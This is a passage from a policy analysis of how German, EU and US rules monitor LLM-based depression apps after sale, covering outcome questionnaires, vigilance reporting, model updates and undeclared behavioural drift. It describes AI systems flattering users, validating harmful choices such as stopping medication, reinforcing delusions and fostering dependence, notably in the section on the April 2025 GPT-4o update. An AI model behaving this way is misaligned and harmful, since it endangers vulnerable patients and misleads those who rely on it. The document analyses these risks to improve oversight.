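"Post-market evidence" can mean three quite different things.

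| Kind of evidence | Question it should answer | Who receives it | How often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome measurement | Do patients use the app, like it and feel better? | BfArM, which publishes the main results | Twice a year |
| Vigilance | Did the app contribute to a death or other serious harm? | BfArM | Within 15 days of the maker learning of it, sooner in the worst cases |
| The maker's own surveillance | Is the app still as safe and useful as its file claims? | The maker, and a notified body for the higher classes | Continuously, with a report every year or two |

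Outcome measurement is part of the German payment scheme. EU device law requires vigilance and surveillance for every medical app with a CE mark, whether or not insurers pay for it.

### What makers report to BfArM

Germany introduced post-market outcome measurement by law in 2024, and the Bundesministerium für Gesundheit set out the details in its ordinance of 27 January 2026. In its October 2025 draft, the ministry said it wanted to learn how patients use the apps in ordinary care, make information on use and satisfaction public, and encourage makers to compete on quality, but it did not list finding harm as an aim.

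Makers collect the data for each calendar quarter and report two quarters at a time. The duty takes effect in stages.

| What the maker reports | First report due |
| --- | --- |
| Minutes of use, frequency of use, drop-out, prescriptions redeemed | 15 April 2027 |
| Satisfaction, and one general question about health | 15 April 2028 |
| A questionnaire specific to the patient's condition, at the start and end of treatment | 15 April 2029, with data collection from January 2028 |

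The first report will cover the second half of 2026, according to Covington (2026), so BfArM has no results yet.

A patient counts as having dropped out of a 90-day course after three weeks without using the app, even if they come back later. Patients can refuse the surveys, and the maker may remind them only once. BfArM checks whether the results are plausible and can ask the maker for more information if something looks wrong. It publishes the main results once a maker has reported usage frequency for at least 200 people in a quarter. An average listed app would easily pass that number, but one with 700 patients a year might never reach it.

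Only permanently listed apps have to report, so the duty does not cover patients who use an app while its maker is still trying to prove that it works. Apps that proved only that they improve how care works are exempt from the health questions, but hardly any apps have been listed on that basis.

Deutsches Apotheken Portal's *Vier Jahre DiGA-Rahmenvereinbarung* reports that eleven industry associations want lawmakers to cut the new measurement rules as superfluous. In its draft, the ministry estimated the running cost at €57,000 a year for all makers together, or about €1,200 for each of the 48 apps permanently listed at the end of 2025. Even ten times that amount would be small compared with the cost of a trial. Covington raises a more serious objection, that the measurement is unlikely to improve the apps' quality much.

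### Would the questionnaire capture harm?

The questionnaire in the ordinance's annex has six items. In the five on satisfaction, patients rate whether the app was easy to understand, whether it worked reliably, whether they got help with questions, whether they understand their illness better, and whether they would recommend the app to friends and relatives. In the sixth, they compare their health with how it was before treatment, on a seven-step scale from "very much worse" to "very much better".

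No item is directly about harm, so a patient who has stopped seeing friends, put off a doctor's appointment or received an upsetting reply has nowhere to report it. Patients can say in the health question that they feel worse, but most of that information is lost before it reaches BfArM, because the maker reports the answers only as averages and a few measures of spread.

Suppose 100 patients using Seerose, the imaginary depression app, answer the health question, and its maker scores the answers from −3 to +3. In the earlier trial example, eight users got markedly worse, compared with two people in the comparison group. The table shows what BfArM would receive in each case.

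| | Two patients worse | Eight patients worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Much worse (−2) | 2 | 8 |
| Unchanged (0) | 18 | 12 |
| A little better (+1) | 40 | 40 |
| Much better (+2) | 40 | 40 |
| **Reported to BfArM:** mean | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Lowest and highest answer | −2 and +2 | −2 and +2 |
| Lower quartile, median, upper quartile | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 |

Four times as many patients got worse, but BfArM would see only a slightly lower mean and a slightly wider spread, either of which could have a harmless explanation. For four of the five satisfaction items, the annex requires the number of patients who chose each answer. BfArM will know how many patients would not recommend Seerose to a friend, but not how many felt worse after using it. The maker already has that number and could report it with almost no extra work.

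The condition-specific questionnaires should be much better at detecting harm. If Seerose's maker uses the PHQ-9, it will have scores from the start and end of treatment for each patient who answers both times, and can count those who got worse by five points. The PHQ-9 also has an item on thoughts of death or self-harm. The annex again requires averages and spread, but allows for further data depending on the questionnaire. BfArM will list suitable questionnaires in its guide, and could also ask there for the number of patients who got worse.

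Even a better questionnaire would miss some patients. Patients answer the health question inside the app, in the last week of a 90-day course. Someone who stopped using the app in week four because it upset them is unlikely to see the question, and someone who died by suicide can't answer it. Trials of DiGA lost about a fifth of app users on average, even though researchers followed them up. The annex requires results with and without the people who dropped out or did not respond, but it does not explain how to include someone who gave no answer.

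There is also no comparison group to show how many patients would have got worse without the app. BfArM could at least check whether unusually many Seerose patients feel worse by comparing them with patients using other depression apps, provided that the two groups are similarly ill.

### Performance-based pay and the meaning of heavy use

Since 1 January 2026, German law has required at least 20% of each app's price to depend on its performance, and makers and insurers must renegotiate agreements that lack such a component. At the average negotiated price of €227, that is at least €45 per prescription. Covington expects the new measurements to have a decisive effect on price negotiations. The ministry's draft left insurers and makers to agree how much each measurement should count.

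What insurers pay for matters more with an LLM tool than with a scripted app. A patient who has finished a scripted course has little reason to stay in the app for hours. The maker of an LLM tool can easily increase use, for example by having it end every reply with a question or tell patients how much it looks forward to their next talk. If insurers paid for minutes of use, they would reward these tactics.

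Heavy use can be a sign of benefit or of dependence. Two patients might each spend 210 minutes a week with Seerose. One plans the next day's activities with it for half an hour every evening and has started going out again. The other talks to it through most of Saturday night, has stopped answering friends' messages and panics when the server is down. Average minutes of use would not distinguish them. The experiment by Fang, Liu and colleagues linked heavy daily use to dependence but could not show whether the use caused the dependence or the reverse.

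The drop-out figures have a similar problem. A patient who recovers in week six and stops using Seerose counts as a drop-out, while one who can't stop using it counts as a completer. The annex labels completion *Erfolg der Nutzung*, or "success of use". Completion is a reasonable shorthand for success in a scripted course, since patients who leave early miss part of the treatment.

The usage data can still reveal dependence if BfArM looks beyond the average. Makers must state how many minutes a week they recommend and justify the figure. They also report how use varies between patients in each week of treatment. If Seerose's maker recommends 60 minutes and a quarter of its patients use it for more than 200 by week ten, BfArM has a good reason to ask why. The number of patients who go straight on to another prescription could also suggest dependence, although some of them will need longer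 treatment.

Insurers could avoid rewarding dependence by tying the variable part of the price to the results of the condition-specific questionnaires once they arrive. This would instead tempt makers to build tools that flatter patients, because flattery may improve the ratings. The ordinance forbids makers to design the questionnaires to favour certain answers, but that rule does not cover the tool's conversations with patients in the three months before the questionnaires.

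### A harmful change on 2 January

Suppose Seerose has a permanent listing, and on 2 January its maker changes the written instructions to make the tool warmer. The new version agrees too readily with patients who want to withdraw from other people.

| Date | What BfArM could learn |
| --- | --- |
| 2 January | Nothing; the change reaches every patient |
| 31 March | Nothing; the quarter ends, and most patients who answered the health question began with the old version |
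| 30 June | Nothing; the quarter ends, and most respondents have used only the new version |
| 15 October | Combined figures for both quarters |

The maker may report earlier, but it has until 15 October, 286 days after the change. At 12,000 patients a year, about 9,400 people would start using Seerose in that time. If the maker had made the change on 2 July, BfArM might have had to wait until 15 April the following year for the report.

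Even then, BfArM might not see the problem. Suppose 3,000 patients answer the health question in a quarter, and the change makes one in 100 of them "very much worse" when they would otherwise have been "a little better". Those 30 patients lower the mean by 0.04 points. Makers report figures to one decimal place, so rounding could easily hide the drop.

Half-yearly outcome figures are frequent enough for negotiating prices, but they were not designed to warn of harm. Detecting a harmful change within weeks depends on vigilance reporting or the maker's own surveillance.

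### What counts as a serious incident

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, an incident is a malfunction of a device or a deterioration in its performance. The term also covers errors that the device's design makes likely, inadequate information from the maker and undesirable side effects. An incident is serious if it led, or might have led, to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. An app can lead to these outcomes indirectly, without physically injuring anyone. If Seerose encouraged a patient's plan for suicide and a relative stepped in, its maker should report this even though the patient survived.

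The maker must report a serious incident as soon as it has established that a causal link to its device is reasonably possible. The latest date depends on how grave the event is:

- 2 days after the maker learns of a serious threat to public health
- 10 days after it learns of a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health
- 15 days after it learns of any other serious incident

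A maker that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it anyway. The maker then investigates and, if necessary, takes corrective action, which for Seerose could mean restoring the old instructions that afternoon. German law also requires people who use or operate devices professionally to report suspected serious incidents to BfArM, and patients can report them too.

In theory, this closes most of the gap that outcome measurement leaves, with one exception. If the maker has documented a side effect as expected and quantified how often it occurs, it only has to report a significant increase, not each case. That is sensible for a skin rash under a sensor patch. But the maker of a therapy tool might try to classify worsening depression as an expected side effect, and BfArM would then hear about individual patients only if their number rose significantly.

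### Why a bad conversation may never become a report

Vigilance works well when a device visibly fails. If an insulin pump delivers ten times the right dose, the patient goes to hospital and the pump's log shows what happened. When an LLM tool gives a bad reply, it is running normally and shows no error, and the reply may read well. The harm may come days later, and it looks like the illness the tool was supposed to treat.

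BfArM learns of such a case only if someone connects the harm with the conversation, recognises the reply as a fault in the device, and tells the maker or the authority. The maker must also accept that the reply could have contributed. Each step can easily fail. The patient may have found the reply comforting, and the family may not know that the conversations exist. Adam Raine's parents found his exchanges with ChatGPT only when they searched his phone after his death. A doctor who prescribed Seerose in a single video call may never hear what happened to the patient.

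If each of the four steps happened half the time, about one serious failure in 16 would lead to a report. In the earlier example, we would expect ten serious failures among 10,000 users, and the chance that BfArM would hear of none is about 52%. The figure of one half is only illustrative, but even if each step happened 80% of the time, about six failures in ten would go unreported.

There seems to be no published report of a serious incident with a German mental health app. This is weak evidence that the apps are safe, partly because BfArM publishes makers' notices about corrective action rather than the individual incident reports it receives. The United States does publish individual reports, but the FDA has not yet authorised any LLM therapy tool for them to cover. Vigilance systems don't cover general chatbots, so the public learns about harm from them mainly through lawsuits, journalists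 and researchers.

The Therabot trial better shows what vigilance could miss. Staff corrected 13 inappropriate replies because they were reading all the messages. Most of those replies would probably not have counted as serious incidents, and without the staff, probably no one would have reported them. The fifth premise is therefore doubtful for an unsupervised tool that relies on patients and doctors to notice harm. It is more plausible for a tool like Limbic's Unpacked, where clinicians review the sessions.

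### What the maker can see

The maker of an LLM tool can keep a transcript of everything the device does, which gives it better evidence than almost any other device maker has. The Medical Device Regulation requires makers to gather and analyse data on their devices in use and to update the risk file accordingly. Makers of class IIa devices write a safety report at least every two years, and makers of class IIb devices write one at least every year. Makers of class I devices write a simpler report, which the authority sees only on request.

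But the regulation does not require anyone to read conversations. A maker could meet its duties mainly by reviewing complaints and published studies, which is roughly what the maker of a scripted app would do. The notified body can ask for more, though it has no standard for how many conversations a maker should read.

Privacy is an obstacle to reading more of the conversations. Patients tell a therapy tool things they may never have told anyone, and some would say less if they knew that an employee might read them. A smaller obstacle is that the ordinance bars makers from using outcome measurement data for other purposes without the patient's consent. If a patient answers "very much worse", the maker would arguably need consent before it telephoned them or looked up their conversations to find out what went wrong. The maker could ask for this consent at the start of treatment, and it would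 help if BfArM recommended this.

The maker also has mixed motives. It wants to find a dangerous fault before the press reports it, but each serious incident it confirms can lead to bad publicity, a corrective action or the loss of the listing. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their AI products working well after sale, but that in her experience they do not always do so. She considers current monitoring standards too loose.

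### Should better monitoring buy earlier approval?

In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency reasons that a review before sale can't fully capture a device whose outputs vary and which may change later if its maker or the foundation model's developer alters something. The FDA describes three ways the maker could monitor such a device: repeating the original benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, or watching for signs that performance is getting worse.

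Innolitics makes the strongest case for trading trial evidence before launch for monitoring after it. A trial measures one version of the product in one group of people, months before launch, and the maker has to pay for it before earning anything. Some companies go bankrupt at that stage. Monitoring covers the version patients are using and can find failures nobody predicted. Innolitics concludes that the trade would save makers time and money while giving the FDA more evidence. The consultancy has a commercial interest here, but its point about coverage is sound. In one year, an average listed DiGA reaches 80 times as many people as a trial arm of 150.

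However, patients suffer the harm that monitoring discovers. A trial would reveal a common failure after it had harmed a few patients, whereas monitoring might reveal it after it had harmed several hundred. A regulator may also find it hard to withdraw a product that patients already use, as BfArM found when a court put the migraine app sinCephalea back in the agency's directory.

How well monitoring works also depends on how much of it the maker does. Dartmouth's staff corrected about one Therabot reply in 2,000. If 12,000 patients a year used a tool as much as people used Therabot, it would send about 260,000 replies a month. Clinicians who read a random 1% of them would find one or two bad replies a month. If an update then doubled the rate, they would need about six months of reading to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A tenfold rise would be obvious within the first month.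 Clinicians could notice the smaller increase sooner if software selected the most worrying conversations for them, but they would still need to read some at random to find problems the software misses.

The trade makes more sense for some kinds of uncertainty than for others.

| What is uncertain before sale | What monitoring could add |
| --- | --- |
| Whether patients improve because of the tool | Very little without a comparison group |
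| Whether it seriously harms one patient in 50 | The answer, but a trial would find it with fewer people harmed |
| Whether it seriously harms one patient in 1,000 | The answer, if someone reads enough conversations; no affordable trial could give it |
| How it will behave after later changes | The only direct evidence |

The FDA could therefore reasonably accept uncertainty about a depression tool's rare harms and later changes, because no maker can remove that uncertainty in advance. It has much less reason to give up a trial with a proper comparison group, since monitoring can't replace one. Under the TEMPO pilot, the FDA already gives up more than such a trial for a few products.

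It is unclear whether the FDA would accept the trade in practice. Lenz, who advises device companies, says earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after sale to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her experience the agency's device centre has been reluctant to use that option. The agency is also asking who should do the monitoring. Arnold & Porter list clinicians, health care institutions and professional societies among the candidates, along with manufacturers. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the FDA may rely heavily on updates from the companies.

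Industry has not fully accepted monitoring after sale either. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce accepts that requirements should include controls after sale, as long as these are proportionate to a device's risk. Healthcare Dive reported that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes universal monitoring requirements. The group argues that existing quality rules already provide for surveillance and that no single method suits every AI device. The second point is fair, since software that measures tumours and software that talks to depressed people need different checks. But it is hard to see why the FDA should ask for less evidence before sale if makers don't accept specific duties afterwards.

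Those duties would also have to be enforceable. According to Lenz, the FDA may need new legal powers for some of its ideas about controls after sale. If the agency required less evidence before sale without gaining those powers, it would be relying on promises it might be unable to enforce.

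## How the schemes treat model updates

In the earlier example, Seerose's maker rewrote the app's instructions on 2 January to make it warmer. The maker had to tell BfArM only if this was a significant change, meaning one large enough to require notifying the authority or a new review of the product. The argument for relying on a scheme assumes, as its sixth premise, that the listed tool is still the one that was tested. The rules on significant changes are the main protection for that premise, but a tool's behaviour can also shift without anyone declaring a change.

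The maker of a scripted app can judge an edit by reading it, because patients see the edited sentence itself. With an LLM tool, changing one sentence in the instructions may alter every reply, and the maker has to test the tool to find out how.

### What the German ordinance counts as significant

Section 18 of the DiGA ordinance, which the Bundesministerium für Gesundheit amended in January 2026, defines a significant change in two ways. The change either alters the information in the app's directory entry, or it materially affects whether the app meets the requirements in one of these areas:

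- safety, function and quality
- data protection and data security
- the proof of benefit, including the patient groups for which the maker has proved it or wants to prove it

These areas date from 2020. The amendment mainly makes it easier to correct the directory. Makers can now report minor editorial changes and certain other details in a "simple notice". In the October 2025 draft, Germany's Federal Ministry of Health gave examples such as the manufacturer's name, the language version and the hardware the app runs on. Makers must bundle these changes and may send up to four notices a year for each app. The ministry expects two to be enough in most cases.

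Simple notices cover only the directory entry, so makers can't use them to report small changes to the tool itself. If Seerose's maker adjusts the instructions every fortnight, each adjustment is either significant and requires a full review, or not reportable at all.

### Who decides, and what an unreported change risks

The maker first decides whether to report a change to BfArM, which provides a checklist for this. A single "yes" means that the maker should probably report the change. The 2020 edition of BfArM's guide for makers, *Das Fast-Track-Verfahren für digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen (DiGA) nach § 139e SGB V*, says that they don't have to fill in the checklist or keep a copy. A maker in doubt can ask BfArM for advice, which cost €2,000 at the time.

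The guide's examples of significant changes are a new price and a new location for stored data. Support for a new operating system, a purely visual redesign and updates needed to fix errors do not count as significant. These examples work well for scripted apps, but none of them involves a change in the app's responses to patients.

The underlying statute, in the August 2020 text of Gesetze im Internet's *§ 139e Verzeichnis für digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen; Verordnungsermächtigung*, requires makers to report a significant change without delay after making it. BfArM then has three months to decide whether to amend the directory entry or remove the app. It can ask once for missing information and allow the maker up to three months to supply it. The guide is stricter on timing and expects the report three months before the change. It also applies the duty to provisional listings, so a maker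 can't replace the model during its trial without reporting it. Processing a change notice costs up to €4,900, according to FIM-Portal, a catalogue of German administrative procedures.

If BfArM learns of an unreported change, it gives the maker a deadline, usually of four weeks or less, and can threaten a penalty of up to €100,000. Under the 2020 text, the maker pays only if it misses the deadline. An app with 12,000 prescriptions a year at the average negotiated price earns about €2.7 million, so the full penalty would be under 4% of its annual revenue. Removal from the directory is the more serious threat. But BfArM can act only if it learns of the change, and someone who opens the app can't see that its maker has reworded the model's instructions.

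### The notified body and the AI Act

EU device law can also require a review of a change. The maker of a class IIa or IIb device must tell its notified body about planned substantial changes to its quality system or to the range of devices that system covers. For class III devices, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety or performance. Makers of class I devices again assess changes themselves.

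These duties are separate from the duty to BfArM, and the thresholds may differ. In its *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf zur Zweiten Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung*, the trade association BVMed warned that rebuilding apps to collect the new outcome data might be a significant change under device law. BVMed was arguing against the data requirement, so it had reason to exaggerate. But if adding a survey and a usage log could be a significant change, replacing the model that writes the replies surely is one.

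The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the maker did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, the Act expressly exempts changes that the maker described in advance in its technical file. Most LLM tools don't learn in this way, because their makers replace one finished model with another. Under the general definition, though, a replacement planned in the original assessment still seems not to count as a substantial modification. Once the high-risk duties apply to medical devices, in August 2028, a forced change of model could also end an older tool's exemption from them.

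Germany's federal IT security office began piloting advance approval of health app updates for data security in February 2026, according to VATupdate, a tax news site. The office certifies a maker's process for developing and changing software instead of certifying each version. The certificate lasts three years, with yearly audits, and the maker no longer has to report updates or have them recertified. This could be a model for updates to therapy tools, but it is much easier to audit whether a development process is secure than whether it keeps a chatbot from flattering patients.

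### Changes approved in advance in the United States

The maker of an FDA-cleared device normally has to apply again if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA approved a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the changes listed in the plan without a new application, as long as each one passes the agreed tests. Covington dates the first such plans to 2020, several years before Congress expressly authorised them. Innolitics described the arrangement to the FDA's advisers as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved".

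The FDA's guidance divides a plan into three parts. Seerose's maker might write one for moving to a newer version of its foundation model.

| Part | What it contains | Possible content for Seerose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of modifications | The changes the maker may make | A newer version of the same supplier's model, for the same patients and purpose |
| Modification protocol | Tests, pass marks and the procedure for release | Both versions answer the same simulated patients; the new one must not miss more hints at suicide |
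| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, and how the maker controls them | The new version may recognise danger better but flatter patients more, so clinicians compare samples |

The first part is the hardest to write. A maker that retrains its own X-ray software can say what it will change and why, but Seerose's maker does not know what its supplier's next model will be like or when it will appear. It can specify the tests, but it can describe the change only as a switch to whatever model the supplier releases next. The FDA might reasonably refuse to approve that, or might accept it if the tests were demanding enough.

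It is unclear whether the FDA has accepted a change plan for any generative tool. Innolitics points to UpDoc, a device the FDA cleared in December 2025, which uses an LLM for a narrow function under a clinician's supervision. The LLM handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the treatment, so changing the model would matter less than in a therapy tool. It is also unclear whether UpDoc's clearance included a change plan. Products in the TEMPO pilot can't get a plan by this route until they apply for authorisation.

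In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggests that a maker could repeat the original benchmarks on a modified device, possibly under a change plan. It also asks which changes makers could handle within their own quality systems, without a new application. For now, makers must follow the existing rules.

### Four updates to Seerose

Suppose Seerose has a permanent listing and its maker is considering four updates.

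| Update | Significant under section 18? | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A reworded instruction | Depends on its effect | The maker must test it to find out |
| A stricter crisis filter | Probably | It is meant to affect safety |
| A new version of the same foundation model | Very probably | The trial tested replies from the old version |
| A switch to another supplier | Yes, in nearly all cases | New replies, and usually a new company handling patients' data |

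The reworded instruction is the most troublesome case, because makers will do it most often. Suppose the maker changes "be supportive" to "be warm and validate the patient's feelings". It may see this as a matter of style and report nothing. But if the new wording makes Seerose agree with patients who want to withdraw from their friends, the change was significant from the first day. Whether a change is significant depends on its effect, which the maker learns only by testing. Section 18 does not require a test, so a maker that tests carefully will find more changes it has to report than one that doesn't.

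Section 18 covers material effects on safety without limiting them to harmful ones, so an improvement such as the stricter crisis filter probably counts. The maker could call the update an error fix, which the guide exempts. But a stricter filter also produces more false alarms, and patients who keep getting a crisis message when they are merely sad may stop being frank.

If the maker has to wait three months to release a better filter, patients go without it for that time. In the earlier examples, 12,000 patients together hint at suicide about 2,400 times a year, or 600 times in three months. If the old filter misses 15% of these hints and the new one misses half as many, the delay means about 45 more missed hints. When a serious incident has shown that the filter is faulty, device law requires the maker to take corrective action, and the payment scheme should not delay that.

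The maker might argue that the guide's exemption for operating systems should also cover a new version of the same model, since another company updates both, but the analogy is poor because an operating system displays the therapy while a foundation model writes it. Once the maker reports the change, BfArM can remove the app if it no longer meets the requirements. It is harder to judge whether a trial of the old version still proves the benefit of the new one, because the ordinance has no rule on this. BfArM could demand a new trial, accept a comparison of the two versions or leave the entry unchanged.

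Switching suppliers is the clearest case of a significant change, partly because patients' messages would go to a different company and probably to different servers. The guide names a change of storage location as significant. This reason is unrelated to therapy, and it doesn't apply if the maker runs both the old and the new model on its own servers. The maker then has to rely on the same vague test as for a new version, even though the replies may differ more between suppliers than between versions.

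BfArM could remove much of this uncertainty by adding one checklist question about whether the change affects the tool's responses to patients. For small changes, a short notice with test results would be enough, and makers should be able to send it on the day they release a safety fix.

### When the supplier decides

The rules are written as if the maker decides when to change its product. But a maker that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic has to change its product when the supplier retires the version it uses.

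| Event | Length |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's minimum notice before retiring a public model (2025 policy) | 60 days |
| OpenAI's notice to developers before removing GPT-4.5, a preview model (2025) | 3 months |
| Time from release to retirement of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024–2025) | 16 months |
| BfArM's decision on a significant change | 3 months, or more if information is missing |
| Average provisional listing | 20 months |

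If Seerose's provisional listing had begun on the day Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out and lasted the average time, the model would have been withdrawn about four months before the listing ended. The notice periods also conflict, because a maker given 60 days' notice of a withdrawal can't report the change to BfArM three months ahead, even if it chooses a replacement and files on the first day. Unless Seerose's maker has already prepared for the change, it must miss BfArM's deadline or switch Seerose off.

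Suppliers retire old models because they occupy expensive computers that newer models could use, and because few customers still want them. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models, but it did not promise to keep the models available to customers. Most suppliers would not delay a retirement for a customer as small as a therapy company.

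### Pinning, local models and the master file

Makers can at least prevent sudden changes to their tools by pinning a model version. Suppliers commonly offer both a general name, which always points to the latest version, and a dated name, which points to the same version until it is retired. Pinning to the dated name takes almost no effort, and any scheme that lists LLM tools should require it. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate both pinning and notice of changes with their suppliers now.

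A maker can keep using one version of a model for as long as it likes only if it has its own copy. It can download a model with publicly available weights and run it on its own servers, as Limbic does for some of its checks. This also keeps patients' messages away from the supplier, but the maker has to pay for the computers, protect them and do without the supplier's improvements. A maker with its own copy may still switch models, as Therabot's did.

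The FDA has proposed a voluntary "foundation model device master file" for device makers who rely on another company's model. The supplier would give the FDA confidential information about its model, and device makers could cite the file in their applications with the supplier's permission. According to Innolitics, the agency would like the file to cover the model's architecture, the source of its training data, its known failures in health care, its safeguards and the supplier's commitments to announce updates. MedTech Dive presents the file as one answer to the problem that neither the device maker nor the FDA may know how a third-party model works.

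The announcement of updates would help Seerose's maker most. The rest of the filing could speed up the FDA's review, but it is confidential, so the maker might never see it. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorise the model for any medical use and that device makers would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness. A maker could therefore be responsible for a product whose most important component the FDA understood better than the maker did.

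Also, few suppliers are likely to submit a master file. The FDA acknowledges that they have limited incentive to disclose this information. Master files are common for medicines, where a company that makes an ingredient may depend on drug manufacturers for most of its sales, but OpenAI does not depend on therapy apps. Innolitics thinks a file could help a supplier stand out from competitors, which is more plausible for a company that specialises in health care. A contract with the supplier would probably protect a maker better than the file, and Covington reports that the FDA is asking about such contracts and about technical controls. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* adds that makers may have to monitor the foundation model underlying their product.

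### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Users soon noticed that its replies praised almost anything. Some posted replies praising a person for stopping their medication. OpenAI later wrote that the model had flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's instructions on 27 April to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day.

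OpenAI said it had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests looked good, and the small share of users given the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the other results. It suspected that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had caused the problem by weakening other signals that limited flattery.

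The update did not change the patient group, price or storage location. If Seerose had used the general name for the current ChatGPT model, its patients could have received such an update before its maker knew about it. Pinning Seerose to a dated version would have avoided this.

If the maker had instead followed an approved change plan and tested the update before adopting it, the result would have depended on the plan's tests. A plan that measured patients' satisfaction and missed hints at suicide could well have let the update through, because users preferred it. The plan would have needed to test for excessive agreement and to give clinicians some authority to stop a release that seemed wrong to them despite good scores.

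The quick withdrawal is an argument for flexible rules. OpenAI corrected the fault within days because it could edit the instructions and restore the old version without seeking approval. Under BfArM's guide, a maker that treated the same correction as a significant change would have to announce it three months ahead. A sensible rule would let makers return to the last approved version at any time and report the change afterwards.

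### Does freezing a tool make it safer?

The cautious approach is to freeze the tool. If the model, instructions and filters stay as they were in the trial, the evidence still applies and no update can introduce a new fault. Clinicians can also learn a frozen tool's weaknesses and watch for them.

But freezing a tool also preserves its faults. OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 greatly improved the model's answers in conversations involving psychosis or mania, at least in the company's own test. Patients with psychosis who used a tool frozen on the earlier version would have missed that improvement.

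It makes sense to freeze the foundation model and the therapeutic instructions for as long as possible, but to let the maker correct filters and crisis contacts quickly. If the maker replaces the model or rewrites the instructions, the trial evidence of benefit may no longer apply, and that evidence is stronger than the evidence about rare harms. Improving a crisis filter sacrifices little evidence about rare harms, because a trial of the usual size provides hardly any. The maker should still check that a stricter filter does not interrupt so many sessions that the therapy stops working.

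A maker can also limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it gradually. With 12,000 patients a year on 90-day courses, about 3,000 people use Seerose at any time. If 5% of them receive the new version first, a fault like GPT-4o's reaches 150 people, and clinicians can read a good share of their conversations before the other patients receive the update.

A maker that rents its model can't freeze it indefinitely, because suppliers retire models. The maker then needs some way to show that the new version is as good as the old. Makers of generic medicines do this without repeating the original trials, by showing that their drug reaches similar concentrations in the blood, which is a good guide to whether it will work as well. Therapy tools have no such measure, because no study has yet linked a chatbot's test scores to its patients' outcomes.

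A new trial could settle the matter, but it would need about 950 patients to show with the usual 80% power that the new version is no more than one point worse on the PHQ-9, if scores have a standard deviation of 5.5 points. That is three times the average size of the German trials, and the new version might be out of use before the trial finished. Comparing how the two versions behave would cost far less. If both miss 5% of simulated hints at suicide, testing each on about 1,900 hints would be enough to show that the new one is no more than two percentage points worse.

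The best available compromise is to compare the old and new versions' conduct before the switch and their patients' results after it. BfArM could accept this, because the ordinance lets it depart from the study rules when they don't suit a product. From 2028, when the condition-specific questionnaires start, makers could also report the questionnaire results separately for each version. Patients would not be randomly assigned to versions unless the maker first released the new one to a random share of them. That would require little more than an ordinary gradual release, and would give BfArM a fair comparison each time the model changed.

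## Behavioural drift that nobody declares

Behavioural drift is a change in how a tool behaves in use that its maker has not declared. Seerose, the imaginary depression app, may treat patients differently in June than in January even if its maker pins the model version, leaves the instructions alone and reports every update. Drift has at least four causes, and only one requires anyone to alter the model or the way it runs.

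| Cause of drift | What changes | Possible with a frozen model? | Best evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent change by the supplier | The model, or the way the supplier runs it | No, if the maker runs its own copy | Simulated conversations about delusions |
| Long conversations | The text the model responds to | Yes | Replayed real conversations |
| Stored memories | The tool's notes about the patient | Yes | Synthetic chats, not therapy |
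| Different patients | Who writes, and how | Yes | Indirect only |

A frozen tool that gets worse in long conversations had the same weakness during its trial. But if patients later talk to it for much longer than the trial participants did, they will see behaviour that the trial hardly tested.

### Ordinary variation between replies

An LLM's replies vary even when nothing has changed. If Seerose mishandles a hint at suicide in 5 of 100 attempts in January and 7 of 100 in February, chance easily explains the difference. A tester therefore needs to know how often an unchanged tool responds differently to the same message.

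How much a chatbot's answers vary when a test is repeated depends on the model. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* had three chatbots rate possible replies to suicidal remarks twice. The two sets of ratings correlated almost perfectly for ChatGPT-4o (0.98) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.99) but less well for Gemini 1.5 (0.73), so a shift that would be alarming in one tool may be normal in another.

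In the best-known early study of drift, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. They ran a similar check by measuring how often the same version disagreed with itself, and found rates of 2.8% and 7.0%, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The method is still sound, although the models are long out of date.

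### Changes behind an unchanged name

The clearest recent measurement of behavioural drift comes from *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), which tested ChatGPT-5 by having another AI model play users with delusions, mania or conspiracy theories in 20-turn conversations. The paper compared its results from October 2025 with another project's results from August, which used the same 14 opening messages and the same model name. In August the model had shown about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In October the ratio was roughly reversed.

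The difference is more likely to come from a change in ChatGPT-5 than from having two teams run the tests, because the results for GPT-4o hardly moved between the two dates. The change was an improvement, but a maker who relied on the August results would still have been wrong about its own product. The model name was a general one that OpenAI could point to a newer version, which is the problem that pinning is meant to solve.

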